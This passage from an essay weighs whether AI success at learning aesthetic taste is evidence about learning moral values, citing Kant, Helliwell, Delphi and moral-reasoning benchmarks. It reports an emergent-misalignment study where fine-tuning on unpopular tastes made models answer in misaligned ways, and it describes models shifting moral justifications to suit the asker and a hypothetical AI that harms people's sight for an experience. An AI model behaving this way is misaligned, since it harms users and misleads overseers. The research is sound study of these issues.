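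Moral judgments also bind people who dislike them. People can skip a song they dislike, but they have to obey the law against theft even if they disapprove of it. Societies therefore publish and enforce their moral rules, which makes it easier for a machine to learn what a society demands. It is harder to learn whether a demand is justified, because a majority's approval of a rule doesn't show that the majority may impose it on everyone else.

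Moral decisions often affect people who don't get to judge them, whereas a user who rates a birthday card is the person the card has to please. If a plan slightly benefits nine people and ruins a tenth, and researchers ask only the nine, the ratings will reflect the tenth person's interests only as far as the others care about him, however many ratings the researchers collect. Animals and future generations are always in his position. This makes moral value harder to learn, though people do write in defence of those who can't speak for themselves, and a model can learn from that writing too.

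Finally, two people can disagree about whether coriander tastes good without either being wrong, and a model can learn both tastes accurately. But if they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, most people would say that at least one of them is mistaken. A model can still report who believes what, which is no harder than reporting who likes coriander. If it has to decide what to do, though, it must take a side or find a compromise, and the ratings don't determine which it should do.

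Kant complicates this contrast. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he agreed that there is no disputing what is merely agreeable. A man who calls Canary wine agreeable should accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. But Kant thought it would be absurd to call a building beautiful "for me", because anyone who calls something beautiful is demanding that everyone agree, not predicting that they will. He thought no proof could support this demand. If he didn't like a poem, learning that it followed the critics' rules wouldn't change his mind. People also demand everyone's agreement when they make moral judgments, but Kant thought those judgments rest on a rational principle that can be stated.

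If Kant is right, beauty is closer to morality than personal liking is, and most preference models have learned only what people like. When raters say which of two pictures they prefer, they are reporting a personal liking, as a man does when he says he enjoys a wine. Even a perfect model of their answers would be weak evidence that a machine could learn a value that everyone ought to accept. A model that learned which pictures people *ought* to find beautiful would be much better evidence, but we couldn't confirm that it had succeeded by counting votes.

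### When a departure from human taste is a merit

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, points out that proposals to align AI with human values usually cover all human values, including aesthetic ones. An AI's aesthetic values could also differ from people's. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than shape, while people do the opposite, so a future system might value features that people hardly notice. In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, she also imagines a system with a different threshold for boredom that would keep producing almost the same painting. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's example of a mind that replays one experience forever.

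Helliwell nevertheless doesn't want AI to match human taste completely. People have often rejected art they later admired, and an AI that gave Van Gogh's contemporaries only what they liked would not have painted his pictures. She also thinks AI images have already contributed their own kind of weirdness, which comes from failing in ways no human artist would. Some artists seek out the misplaced features and extra fingers that Hong and colleagues worked to remove. Helliwell thinks her case supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate view of alignment, on which AI should share some human values but need not match every human preference.

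One of the interviewers suggested that people may have valued such art all along without knowing it, in which case an AI aligned with their deeper values would have produced it. Helliwell replied that a system that learns from people's behaviour has no access to values they don't yet show, although she would concede the point if someone solved that problem.

If departing from current taste can be a merit, making art has a looser standard of success than giving moral advice. A picture that people dislike may be a failure or may be ahead of its time, and a generator can fail many times and still succeed by making one discovery. Good results under this standard are weak evidence that a system would meet a stricter one. The looser standard doesn't apply to predicting people's preferences, because a model that predicts they will choose one picture is wrong if they choose another, however good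 the first is.

Departures from accepted morality can be merits too, as the first opponents of slavery showed. But a bad painting harms hardly anyone, whereas a system that acts on a bad new moral idea may harm people who never agreed to the experiment. An artistic idea can do the same. In Helliwell's example, an AI impressed by restaurants that serve dinner in the dark, so that guests notice the food more, might permanently damage people's sight to give them the experience all the time. A powerful system can therefore have freedom in matters of taste only if its moral judgment is already reliable, which is a reason not to treat art as practice for morality.

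### Delphi's moral judgments

In practice, engineers often train for both kinds of value the same way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. If a rater prefers one reply to another, the model gets the same signal whether the preferred reply was kinder or just better written.

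Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, isolates moral judgment better, although its training data also cover etiquette. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them made by educated, white Americans hired online. Delphi takes a short description and returns a verdict. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

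The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that Delphi's verdicts on new situations matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without any examples. Some of Delphi's lead probably came from learning what kind of answer the researchers wanted, since the older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included examples. With a thousandth of the training set, about 1,700 judgments, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent, and the rest of the data added only about six points. The optimists would expect this if a language model has already picked up most of ordinary morality from text.

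Because moral judgments are expected to be consistent, Delphi's developers could run a test that has no obvious counterpart in taste. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and assumed that every group has every right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105. It disagreed most often about groups defined by wealth or class, especially poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have reflected how the world treats people rather than how it should treat them.

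Members of the public found worse failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors to the website also easily got it to endorse racism and genocide. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with questionnaires designed for people and concluded that it was sensitive to wording and "markedly incomplete" as a description of moral opinion, even for English-speaking North America.

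Even a perfectly accurate Delphi would face another objection. Its developers presented it as a description of people's moral judgments, not a guide to what is right, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that any system that gives moral verdicts reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. A description of people's opinions should include the conflicts between them, so it will contradict itself if it is used as a guide. A model of taste rarely has this problem, because it can recommend the Monet to one person and the cat poster to another.

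Rawls later argued that ethics has to use general principles to correct judgments, as well as judgments to find principles. Delphi's developers tried this by combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined system splits a situation into parts and rewords it, then collects Delphi's judgment of each version and the judgments that follow from the rules. It checks these for contradictions, such as Delphi labeling an act wrong but a rewording of it acceptable, and chooses the set of judgments with the fewest conflicts.

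The rules raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on provocative cases that visitors had submitted, and lowered it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones. Ban and colleagues got better pictures when they combined a learned preference score with written checklists. So stated criteria can repair some faults of a learned model in both domains. They may help more with morality, because moral rules are meant to override people's reactions in some cases, and few people think the rules of composition should do the same.

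### Agreeing with majorities and judging hard cases

Newer language models agree with most people on many moral questions without special training, but they can still misrepresent how divided people are. The Moral Machine project asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that larger models closely match people's overall preferences in these dilemmas, but in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. If 60 per cent of people would save the younger of two pedestrians and a model always chooses to, its answer matches the majority's but greatly overstates the strength of their preference. The survey also reports that models' judgments change with the language of the prompt.

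The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models have moral values closer to people's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgment rests on several distinct foundations. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. Both results could hold, because a model may reach the usual verdict on a dilemma while giving foundations such as loyalty or authority less weight than most people do. That would matter in unusual cases, where the foundations support different verdicts.

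For hard cases, agreement with a majority is a poor test, since the majority may be wrong or may not exist. MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, uses criteria that professional philosophers wrote for what a good analysis of each case should include. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that it has made models look worse than they are. The philosophers wrote lists of criteria, but the models had to write essays, and nobody fits every consideration into an essay. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models for lists too, the scores rose sharply:

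| Model | Share of philosophers' criteria covered by its essays | Share covered by its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores on the essays by 18.4 points on average.

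The results are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. The small Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' points in its lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did but wrote much worse essays. Many models therefore seem to know what might matter, and the more capable ones are better at using that knowledge. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks measure different abilities.

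They also cite a finding that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes related research in which models contradicted their own abstract principles when judging particular cases, or changed their justifications to suit who seemed to be asking. Similar behaviour might be tactful in a model of taste, but it is a fault in a model that makes moral judgments, because the right verdict doesn't depend on who is asking.

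### Whether ethical taste is ahead

People who make the argument from taste usually assume that taste is easier to learn than morals, and ask whether success with taste will carry over. One commenter in an online discussion of alignment has the opposite impression, that AI is already far better at ethical taste than artistic taste. The commenter calls this view very subjective and suggests that the gap may exist because researchers have treated alignment as a core problem for much longer.

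Such a lead could also arise because people have written down more reasons for their moral judgments than for their aesthetic ones. If so, taste is harder to learn than moral judgment, the reverse of what the argument assumes. Learning taste would then be the more impressive achievement, because machines had fewer written reasons to learn from. It would also be less needed as evidence about ordinary moral judgment, since language models already provide direct evidence of that.

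Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, while the model that Zhu and colleagues trained on designers' choices agreed with the designers on 61.1 per cent of pairs. These figures seem to support the commenter, but the designers compared similar versions of one design, whereas many of Delphi's situations, such as helping a friend, are easy to judge. It would be fairer to compare how close each model comes to the rate at which people agree with each other. The design model predicted the panel's choices about as well as another designer would. If two people agreed on 98 per cent of Delphi's situations, Delphi would be further from human performance than the design model, despite its higher score.

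People may also hold the two kinds of taste to different standards. They call a model ethical if it avoids obvious wrongs, but they say it has artistic taste only if its pictures are surprising or moving. The moral equivalent would be to recognise that a practice is wrong when nearly everyone accepts it, as the first abolitionists did with slavery. By that standard, models' ethical taste may be no better than their artistic taste.

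### Training on unpopular taste

Taste and moral conduct may also be connected inside a model. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when narrow training makes a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers had already produced it by training models on medical disinformation, lies and cheating at tasks. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) noticed that these models also tended to prefer unpopular music, art and atmospheres, and tested whether training on such preferences would cause bad behaviour.

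Woodruff chose some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant answers with an unpopular preference. The prompts used to make the examples never mentioned harm. After training on the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions researchers normally use to detect misalignment.

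The training might have had this effect just by teaching the model to express strong opinions. To check, Woodruff made a second set of examples that expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and just as strongly. Training on these caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular preferences still had the effect when the assistant explained them at greater length or stated them more mildly. The results also held for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Woodruff concludes that the unpopularity of the preferences causes the misalignment.

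Readers of the study proposed other explanations, including that the model may have inferred it was playing someone who enjoys provoking people, for example by praising a despised band. One reader suggested testing this by having the assistant confess its tastes with embarrassment, or praise gloomy metal music on a forum where everyone likes it. If the bad behaviour disappeared, the provocative character would be the likelier cause.

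Another reader asked whether the model had become bad or had only learned to say unpopular things. Testing it on topics where popular advice is poor could help distinguish the two. For example, Claude considers "follow your passion" to be overrated career advice. If the trained model still criticised that advice, this would suggest that it had only learned to say unpopular things, while praise would suggest that it had become bad. A third reader reported that training a model on scatological but harmless answers also caused misalignment, so the link may not be specific to taste.

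The experiment does show that training a language model's taste can affect its conduct. Woodruff found that unpopular taste made conduct worse, but didn't show that good taste made it better. Optimists could still find the result encouraging, because a model that represents good taste and good conduct together might learn one partly by learning the other. The result is awkward for Helliwell's proposal, though, because unpopular taste isn't necessarily bad taste. Admirers of the first Impressionists had it, and training a language model to make the departures Helliwell values might also damage its behaviour towards people.

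### A test across models

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether skill at aesthetic judgment predicts skill at moral judgment. Researchers could test this by giving many models new aesthetic and moral questions, matched by how often people agree on the answers. If 75 per cent of people prefer the same picture in a pair, for example, the matching moral question would have the same split. Researchers would score hard moral cases separately, using consistency tests and criteria that the models hadn't seen.

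A simple correlation between the scores would prove little, because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Let T be accuracy on taste, M accuracy on morals and G general ability. The correlation between T and M that remains after allowing for G is

(r_TM − r_TG × r_MG) / √[(1 − r_TG²) × (1 − r_MG²)].

Suppose that models' scores on taste and morals correlate at 0.7, and that each correlates with general ability at 0.8. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between taste and morals is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or only about 0.17. If each correlates with general ability at 0.5 instead, it is (0.7 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.6. The first result would mean that knowing a model's taste adds almost nothing to what we could predict about its morals from an ordinary intelligence test. But with 40 models, a correlation of 0.17 would be hard to tell apart from zero, especially since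 models from the same company aren't really independent.

An experiment on learning would be more informative. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) offers a possible design. Learning programs were given a set of 50 described actions. At each step, a program chose one of ten actions, received a score based on people's judgments of it, and used the score to improve its next choice. The programs differed in which actions they treated as similar, and those that matched people more closely in this respect learned faster and made fewer harmful choices. The result held for ten different values, including honesty and fairness. Researchers could run the same procedure with aesthetic choices and see whether the programs that learn beauty quickly also learn fairness quickly.

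Researchers could also train some copies of a model on considered judgments of taste and others on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare how many moral examples each copy needs to reach the same accuracy. If the copies trained on taste needed far fewer, including for hard cases, success at learning taste would be evidence about moral learning. If they needed just as many, optimists would have to rely on direct evidence from moral judgments. The same copies should also take Woodruff's tests of conduct, because a model could get better at predicting moral judgments while behaving worse.
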